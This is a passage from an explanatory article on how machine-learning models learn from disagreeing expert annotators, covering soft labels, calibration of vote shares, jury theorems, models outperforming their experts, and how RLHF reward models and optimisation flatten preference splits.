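Disagreement therefore stops the model from putting nearly all its probability on one answer, but it does not stop training. If the key contained only "hospital", the gradient would never reach zero, because softmax cannot give any answer exactly 100%, and the score for "hospital" would keep rising relative to the others. With the 6/3/1 split, the average gradient is zero when the score for "hospital" is 0.69 above "GP" and 1.79 above "stay at home". Single-label updates keep moving the scores around that point, though averaging over a batch and taking smaller steps late in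 training both reduce the movement. The same parameters also keep changing as the model trains on other cases.

### Testing the equivalence on photographs

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people as one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. For each of ten random splits, they trained image classifiers from scratch on 8,000 photographs and tested them on the other 2,000. They trained one version on soft labels and another on only the majority labels. For a third, they drew a new label for each photograph from its votes at the start of each of 200 epochs (full passes through the training data).

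As a control, they also ran the sampled-label version five times after shuffling the vote distributions among the photographs. This kept the amount of disagreement in the data the same but assigned it to the wrong photographs.

| Training labels | Loss against the human distribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| Sampled each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |
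| Sampled, from shuffled distributions | 2.297 | 12.0% |

Soft and sampled labels did not differ significantly, as the proof would suggest. The shuffled control did hardly better than guessing among the ten categories, and its loss almost exactly matched that of a model that gives every category 10%. The benefit of soft labels therefore depends on matching each photograph with its own votes, not on adding uncertainty in general.

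The loss cannot fall to zero, because it includes the entropy of the human answers. Subtracting the reported KL divergence from the loss leaves about 0.15, the loss of a model that reproduced every split perfectly. Every trained model's loss was well above that, so the limits derived for unlimited data describe the direction of training better than its result on 8,000 photographs. Accuracy hardly changed. The most accurate version in the study trained on blends of pairs of photographs (mixup), without votes in the loss or sampling. It reached 88.2% accuracy but matched the human distribution less well than soft labels did.

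The equivalence also depends on drawing new labels often. When the program kept each sampled label for several epochs, the loss rose steadily:

| New label drawn every | Loss against the human distribution |
|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.503 |
| 5 epochs | 0.546 |
| 10 epochs | 0.605 |
| 50 epochs | 0.669 |

At the slowest rate, each photograph had only four labels in the run. The model probably had time to fit each label as if it were settled before the next one arrived, so it overcommitted much as it does with majority labels.

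Training on soft labels and training on sampled labels can lead to different parameters even when the average gradient is the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested models along a straight line between the parameters learned with each method. The loss rose by about 2 between them, so the two models were in separate regions of parameter space, although they performed almost identically.

The choice between hard and soft labels may matter more when votes are scarce. If 10% of people would call a photograph a deer, there is a 59% chance that none of five annotators will, and the soft label then gives "deer" a probability of zero. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated this by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph from the full distribution. Hard labels gave a lower loss than soft labels made from the same votes in all 12 comparisons, for example 0.560 against 0.586 with five votes. None of the differences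 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all the results came from one dataset and one type of network.

### Language tasks

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared the main training methods on language and image datasets. Soft labels worked best when a dataset had many careful annotators for each item. On other datasets, models trained on both soft labels and a reference answer were generally best at predicting the reference answer. The ranking of methods depended heavily on whether the researchers scored models against one correct answer or the full set of votes.

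The source of the disagreement may matter too. Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, gave models an extra component that could flatten their predictions on uncertain items. This helped where the answer categories overlapped and annotators had to choose almost at random, but not with offensive language, where annotators' political views affect their answers.

More recent experiments mostly favour keeping every label. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of existing models, using either soft labels or majority labels, and repeated each comparison ten times. They used three datasets: a harder subset of CIFAR-10H; ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; and POPQUORN, which contains ratings of how polite a text is.

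| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human distribution on all three datasets, but accuracy rose only on ChaosNLI. The paper's summary gives an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The reductions on the other two datasets are 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%.

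The lack of accuracy gains is unsurprising because accuracy here only measures whether the model's top answer matches the majority's. A model that reproduces the experts' split has the same top answer as one that has learned the majority label perfectly, so the two would be equally accurate with unlimited data. Soft labels can raise accuracy only by helping a model learn more from limited data, as they apparently did on ChaosNLI.

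*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six text datasets, using language models of two sizes and scoring them on six performance measures. One dataset contained real requests for legal help, which practising lawyers had sorted into areas of law. Two of the simplest methods did best. One trains on soft labels, and the other, repeated labelling, turns every annotation into its own training example. Each clearly beat majority voting in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Of the 20 exceptions across both methods, 15 involved measures that score a model against the majority's answer.

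Some of the alternatives discard dissent less obviously. One method had access to all the labels for an item but trained only on the one to which the model already assigned the highest probability. It did consistently worse than majority voting on ChaosNLI and on a small Arabic dataset about misogyny.

Repeated labelling beat soft labels on ChaosNLI when Kurniawan and colleagues used their larger, 8-billion-parameter model. The two methods have the same average loss, so the advantage must come from how training proceeds. Repeated labelling still did better when the soft-label version got as many training steps. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from being free to fit one annotation at a time, but they did not test this. Repeated labelling also takes more computation, since 100 annotations per item make the training set 100 times larger.

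Matching the votes can lower a model's score on older measures. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that soft labels improved the match with annotators' vote shares but somewhat lowered F1, a score for picking the right categories. The study's hard labels marked an emotion as present if even one annotator had chosen it. If one annotator in four sees anger in a text, a model that correctly predicts 25% will fall below a 50% cut-off, which counts as an error in the F1 score.

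Models trained this way are still poor at predicting which cases will divide people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose only from 0.13 to 0.28. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at telling contested comments from unanimous ones. Soft labels did more to change which comments the models matched annotators on than to improve the overall match.

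### Whether the split is the right target

Singh and colleagues argue that where experts legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy measurement of some hidden answer. The argument is most convincing for questions about people's reactions. If 60% of readers find an email polite, there may be no further fact about whether it "really" is. In that case, a model describes the readers exactly if it gives "polite" a probability of 60%, and a probability of 100% would be wrong about the other 40% of readers.

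*Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. It relies on strictly proper scoring rules, such as cross-entropy, which give the best expected score only when a forecaster reports the true probability. Under any such rule, a yes-or-no answer, even one from a human annotator, scores worse on average than the actual share of people who prefer the response. The share is also more useful when some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, a developer might want to withhold a medical reply that one doctor in ten considers dangerous, but a majority label would leave out that doctor's vote.

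The experiments cannot show whether the distribution of annotators' labels is the right target, because they mostly score models against it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's loss of 0.510 and Singh and colleagues' reductions in divergence both measure how closely a model matches the annotators' labels, which is what soft-label training optimises. The target also depends on who the annotators were. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that demographics affect people's politeness ratings, so recruiting a different panel would change the "correct" distribution.

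A more serious objection is that the share of experts who give an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is true. The doctors in the earlier example agree that a patient with chest pain has a 2% risk of an emergency, but they weigh the harms differently. If six in ten of them would send the patient to hospital, a model trained on their labels learns to give "send" a probability of 60%. That is a good estimate of what doctors would do, but someone who read it as the chance of an emergency would overestimate the risk thirtyfold.

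A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% turn out positive. It can be calibrated to opinions (how often people choose an answer) or to facts (how often that answer is correct). *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two coincide. A hundred people answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions, and on every question the votes for the four options split 60, 20, 10 and 10. The most popular option is correct on 12 of the questions, the second on 4, and the other two on 2 each. An option's share of the vote therefore matches how often it is correct, so options with 60% of the votes are right 60% of the time.

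Nothing about voting guarantees this. Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. They err independently, and all have the same accuracy. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by accuracy / (1 − accuracy), and each no vote divides the odds by the same number. The probability that yes is correct then depends on how good the experts are:

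| Votes for yes | Vote share | Experts right 55% of the time | Experts right 60% of the time | Experts right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 94% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If experts are barely competent, a six-to-four vote implies a probability of about 60% that the majority is right. If they are good, the same vote is strong evidence, and a model that has learned the vote share is badly underconfident about the truth. Singer and colleagues compared vote shares with reference answers in 39 datasets labelled by people and found that the shares were underconfident on average. The two typically differed by 12 percentage points. They also proved that in a very large crowd of people who err independently, vote shares are calibrated to the truth only if nearly everyone is right. For example, if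 1,000 experts are each right 60% of the time, about 60% of them will choose the correct answer, but the majority will almost never be wrong.

Shared errors make soft labels overconfident. If ten experts all learned the same rule from the same textbook, their unanimous vote produces a soft label of 100% but is only as much evidence as one expert's opinion.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, express the difference in one line. Let m be the true probability of a condition in a group of cases to which a model gives the same score. Let a be the rate at which an expert reports the condition when it is absent, and b the rate when it is present. If these rates do not depend on the score, then

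expected share of positive labels = a + (b − a) × m

Suppose radiologists flag 70% of scans with a tumour and 10% of scans without one. If every scan in a group shows a tumour, 70% of the labels will be positive, and if none do, 10% will be. The share of positive labels matches the share of scans with tumours only when 25% of the scans have one, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Hiring more radiologists with the same error rates makes the estimate of the share of positive labels more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the true share of scans with tumours.

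Hanada and Futami show that the problem can arise with real votes. They adjusted an existing model's estimates of the probability that a photograph showed an animal rather than a vehicle, so that the estimates fit the average of three people's labels. The calibration error fell from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points when measured against the votes, but grew when measured against the dataset's reference labels.

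A medical chatbot trained on soft labels could tell a patient that about six in ten doctors would advise going to hospital, if the panel that labeled its training data was representative of doctors. Before it could tell the patient that there is a 60% chance of an emergency, its developers would need to compare its outputs with what later happened to patients.

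## Can a model trained on the experts' average do better than the experts?

A model that has learned how ten doctors split on a question can use that split to give advice in two ways. It can sample, giving each answer as often as the doctors did, or it can always give the most common answer. Either could be called "the experts' average". If every expert labels an equal share of the cases, sampling cannot beat the best expert, but always giving the most common answer sometimes does.

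### Why sampling earns only the average score

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the limit on sampling. Suppose there are k experts, and each training case goes to one of them at random. Let f_i(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to case x. With unlimited data and cross-entropy loss, the model converges to the mean of the experts' distributions:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x)

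Now let r(x, y) be the reward for an answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score R of an expert or a model is its expected reward, Σ_y f(y|x) r(x, y), averaged over the cases. This is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed rewards, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

The inequality holds because a mean cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged. If three doctors are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, the sampling model is right on 70%, no matter how long it trains.

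The proof applies to a model that picks one of the experts' answers, not one that combines them into a new number. If two doctors estimate a patient's risk at 10% and 30% and the true figure is 20%, a model that outputs the mean is more accurate than either doctor.

### Lowering the temperature

Developers control how a language model picks its answer with a setting called the temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the ten doctors who split six to three to one:

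| Temperature | Hospital | GP | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At a very low temperature, the model nearly always gives the answer that most experts would give, which is in effect a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling can beat every expert if and only if this vote can.

A model that gives the experts' most common answer can outperform them even if every expert is usually wrong. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the first gives one wrong answer and the second gives a different one. Their average is 40% for the right answer and 30% for each wrong one. A model that always gives the most common answer is therefore always right, while a model that samples from the average is right 40% of the time, like the experts.

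Lowering the temperature can also make a model less accurate. In the psychiatric case, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia. If schizophrenia is correct, a model that sampled from their votes would be right 37% of the time, but at a very low temperature it would almost always choose obsessive-compulsive disorder and so almost never be right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

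The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a vote is more reliable than a voter. His theorem covers a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that they err independently. The probability that a majority of n voters is right, for odd n, is then

Σ_{j > n/2} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n − j}

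where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. This probability rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct votes settles near p, which is more than half.

With eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The probabilities of exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct votes are 13.2%, 22.0%, 25.7%, 20.0%, 9.3% and 2.0%, which add up to a 92.2% chance that the majority is right.

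Now suppose that the experts all learned from the same flawed textbook, so they make the same mistake on 20% of cases. On the other 80%, they err independently and are each right 87.5% of the time, which keeps each expert's overall accuracy at 70% (0.8 × 87.5%).

| Panel size | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
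| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

No panel of these experts can exceed 80%, however large it is. Even a unanimous verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, because all eleven experts agree on the right answer in about 18% of cases and on the wrong one in 20%.

Dietrich and List (2004) prove a more general version of this limit in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Their jurors see the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, adding jurors only makes the wrong verdict more likely. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time in either case. Even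 a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors would then have a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking more radiologists to read one blurred scan has the same limitation, whereas a biopsy adds new evidence.

Experts can share errors without discussing a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes remain correlated if they have the same evidence, concepts or methods. It also says that adding less competent voters can make a group less accurate. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and they err independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

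*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven AI models judge whether the final answer in a conversation about images matched a reference answer, and two people checked 400 of the conversations. The majority agreed with the human verdict on 96.0% of them, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The vote helped, but less than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. The judges were unanimous on 27.8% of conversations. With independent errors, that would imply an average accuracy of at least 89%, and a majority of eleven such judges would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Errors in the human verdicts may account for some of the gap between 96.0% and 99.9%, but errors the judges shared probably account for most of it.

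### The chess experiment

Chess is a convenient test of the theory because the result of a game does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The networks did not receive the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

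Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The researchers had estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated the test at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, which reproduces the learned distribution, they did not surpass those players, as the averaging proof predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

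To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players. For each position, they compared the move it made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, with gains of more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is uncommon, so the network is less likely to choose it at a low temperature.

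The researchers attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a stronger player who makes random mistakes. To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. Variety was greatest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

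This is weak evidence for their explanation. Players can choose many different moves and still share a blind spot, so variety in moves doesn't show that their errors are independent. The measure also excludes most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique, and there are only three datasets to compare. Alternatively, a network of this size, playing without a board, may reach its limit at about 1500 whatever its training data. The study did not train larger networks, which could have ruled this out.

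A simulation in the same study, where the researchers controlled the errors, gives stronger evidence that diversity matters. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using the correct rule with its own random distortions. A simple model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but that test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. The researchers stress that they have shown only that models can remove experts' errors, not that they can discover solutions human experts could not find.

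### Routes that do not depend on voting

The averaging proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to label each case, but lawyers write more about law and doctors more about medicine. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, while a doctor has the opposite record. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If each of them writes 80% of the training answers in their own field, a model that samples from those answers is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time.

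Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. For two experts a and b, let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards on a case and g_a and g_b the shares of the training answers for it that they write. A sampling model can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

In other words, the better experts on a question must tend to write more about it. People who comment confidently on subjects they don't understand weaken this effect.

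The researchers tested the idea with an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world. In a first experiment on voting, 100 experts each had a random 20% of the facts right and made independent errors on the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

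To test skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert its own areas of knowledge. Each expert had only 1% or 10% of all the facts right. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The researchers present this as a way to avoid misconceptions that non-experts share. However, the experiment seems to have generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so voting may have contributed to the result.

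Abreu and colleagues' third route, *skill generalization*, combines facts when no single expert knows all of them. For example, one expert might know the city where a person died, and another the name of that city's mayor. The researchers trained a larger, 1-billion-parameter model on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. They then tested it on two-step questions that needed facts from two experts.

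| Method | Accuracy on questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| With single facts reworded in several ways | 37% |
| With the intermediate step written out | over 60% |

The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them. Writing out the intermediate step turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. Abreu and colleagues note that this reduces the problem to skill selection. These results show that a model can give correct answers that none of its sources had, which voting alone cannot do. But the facts were artificial and followed a few fixed patterns, and the study did not test whether a model could discover a new skill.

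### The ceiling on measured performance

A game of chess has a winner, but in many fields the only available test is a set of consensus labels. Imagine scoring three models against the majority vote of the eleven experts with independent errors:

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 92% |
| Copies the panel's majority | 92% | 100% |
| Performs like one more independent expert | 70% | 67% |

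The perfect model scores 92% against the consensus because the consensus is right 92% of the time. It appears to err only on cases the experts got wrong. A developer choosing a model by this score would prefer the one that copies the panel's mistakes.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound works for the perfect model and the independent expert in the table, but it fails for the model that copies the panel. With the flawed textbook, a copy of a very large panel would score 100% but be right only 80% of the time. A high score is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if there is reason to think the model's errors differ from the panel's.

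Researchers sometimes treat agreement between two experts as a ceiling on how well a model can do. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) disproves this with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled cases at random, using the same underlying probabilities, and a simple model was trained on their labels. The average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. Comparing the annotators with each other combines the random noise in both sets of labels, whereas the model adds no random noise because it always chooses the likelier label. A model can therefore agree with experts better than they agree with one another, but their random errors still lower its score.

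### What could show that the model is right

The most informative cases for comparing a model with a panel are those on which they disagree. In 1,000 patients, the perfect model would disagree with the panel of eleven on about 78. Because there are only two possible answers, either the model or the panel must be right in each of these cases, and a biopsy or the later course of the disease could show which. If the model were right on all 78, its accuracy would be 7.8 percentage points higher than the panel's.

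Checking the cases where a model and the experts disagree can show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either is. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 cases in which at least one of two models had contradicted the human labels. Many of the supposed model errors were annotators' mistakes, and correcting for them would have raised accuracy to 91% for GPT-4o and 87.5% for o3-mini. The researchers did not accept those figures because they had not checked the cases where models and annotators agreed, and both could have been wrong. A fair estimate also needs a random sample of those cases. In medicine, that sample is hard to get from ordinary records, since doctors rarely order a biopsy when nobody suspects a disease.

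In mathematics, people can check a disputed answer by working it out again. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems across the benchmark were corrected and another 12 were removed. Epoch AI's earlier *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem whose wording contained a mistake. Several models had correctly answered the question as written.

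Agreement among AI models is a poor substitute for such checks. *NepPlural* (2026) had models label the perspectives expressed in 300 Nepali comments about migration. Some models agreed with each other more than native speakers agreed with each other, yet they assigned a perspective to many of the 116 comments that people judged to have none. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this shared error.

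Human labels can expose such errors only if people can agree on them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a non-expert and a professional annotation team label 90 items from astronomy abstracts, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.17). Two leading AI models reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other on the same items. The researchers concluded that they could not validate any judge, human or model, against such unstable labels. They recommended using fewer categories, defined by conditions that people can check, and then measuring human agreement again before scoring any model.

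## What happens when experts' judgments become a reward?

Experts who would struggle to write an ideal reply to a worried patient can usually say which of two replies they prefer, so developers often collect comparisons instead of labels. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a question and a response and outputs one number. This number is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Developers then train the chatbot, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can record how experts disagree, but training a chatbot to maximise its score usually removes that disagreement from the chatbot's responses.

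### How comparisons become a reward

Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This formula is softmax over two answers, and the loss is again cross-entropy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual reading of the formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared preference.

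Suppose 60% of doctors prefer reply A, which sends the patient to hospital, and 40% prefer reply B, which suggests seeing a GP. Writing d for the gap r_A − r_B, the slope of the average loss is

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) − 0.6

This is the predicted probability minus the share of doctors who chose A. It is zero when exp(d) = 0.6 / 0.4, so the gap d settles at ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Training on every doctor's choice preserves the disagreement because the 60/40 split can be recovered from that gap. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the key contains only "A" and the gap keeps growing, as it does with any hard label.

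### How optimisation erases the split

The policy could collect a high reward by writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the chatbot as it was before this stage. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the divergence used earlier to compare two distributions and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

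policy(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here start(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this distribution π\*, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(policy, π\*). The policy doesn't affect β log Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest, which happens when the policy equals π\*.

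After optimisation, the odds of the policy giving A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power of 1/β. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The policy then gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time and the other answer less than 2% of the time, even though four doctors in ten preferred the other answer and the reward model reflected that split.

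| Starting probability of the majority's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 37% |

If the starting policy gives each answer the same probability, β works like a sampling temperature, and at 0.1 the policy usually gives the answer most of the doctors chose. That is an improvement if the doctors disagreed because they made independent errors about a fact, but if they disagreed about how much risk a patient should run, the policy now reflects one side's values.

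The lower rows of the table show a different problem. An answer that the starting model rarely gives can remain rare even if most doctors prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a perfect reward model would not prevent either distortion. The policy reproduces the reward model's split on every question only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all responses equal probability, which no language model does. When they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, the starting model often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one response. They suspect length is the cause, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

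Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output. The policy then maximises the average of r(y) − log policy(y), and the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives 60/40 whatever probabilities the starting model assigned. But without the penalty, the policy can drift away from natural language. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty (high perplexity generally means poor text). The researchers therefore kept the ordinary penalty for responses to which the starting model assigns very low probability. This version reduced the divergence between policy and reward model from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Both policies were still some way from the reward model's split, and the test did not compare them with new human choices.

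### Pooled criteria and the Borda count

When there are more than two possible replies, the reward model has to score them all on one scale. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when annotators compare replies using different criteria that the reward model never receives. They call such missing information *hidden context*, which includes who the annotator was, what they valued and how they read the instructions. They prove that a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons ranks replies by *Borda count*, a reply's average probability of winning against the others.

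Halpern and colleagues' proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to each response's reward. This slope is the sum, over all rival responses, of the predicted probability that the response beats the rival minus the share of people who actually preferred it. At the minimum the sum is zero, so each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted win rate, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

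Suppose ten doctors compare three replies to a patient: go to hospital, see a GP, or stay at home. Six worry most about missing an emergency, and rank hospital first, then the GP, then staying at home. Four worry that the patient will catch an infection in a crowded waiting room, and rank the GP first, then staying at home, then hospital. The reward model is trained only on their choices between pairs of replies.

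| Reply | Preferred to hospital | Preferred to GP | Preferred to home | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| GP | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Stay at home | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Under majority rule "hospital" wins, because six of the ten doctors rank it first. But the reward model scores "GP" highest, because all ten prefer it to staying at home. If the policy started out equally likely to give each reply, training with β at 0.1 would make it suggest the GP about 95% of the time.

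*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. One could still defend the result, since "GP" is no doctor's last choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves. Critics object that it therefore rewards blandness.

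The rule's dependence on which replies people happen to compare is harder to defend. If "stay at home" were left out, "hospital" would win by 60% to 40%, even though no doctor ranked staying at home first. Chatbots generate many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies to the comparisons can change the rewards. The rule also gives doctors a reason to vote tactically. If the six doctors pretended to like "GP" least, its Borda count would fall to 40% and "hospital" would win.

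Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training the reward model. This switches the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. In the example, this step alone changes the chatbot's advice from "GP" to "hospital".

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from well-off families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes the answer 1 unit less useful for the 80% who don't need it and 20 units more useful for the other 20%. Including it adds 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users would prefer the answer without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with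 unlimited data. They also warn that a rule that weighs intensity gives more power to people with extreme preferences.

Pooling does less harm when hidden context acts like random noise. If the variation it causes is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, the reward model normally ranks responses by their average benefit. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because income affects the value of one response far more than the others.

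These proofs assume that training can set each response's reward freely. A real reward model computes all its rewards from the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can sometimes rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

### What reward models do with disputed pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on everyone's choices should give similar scores to two responses that divide people evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The study did not count mild differences as disagreement, and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and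 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

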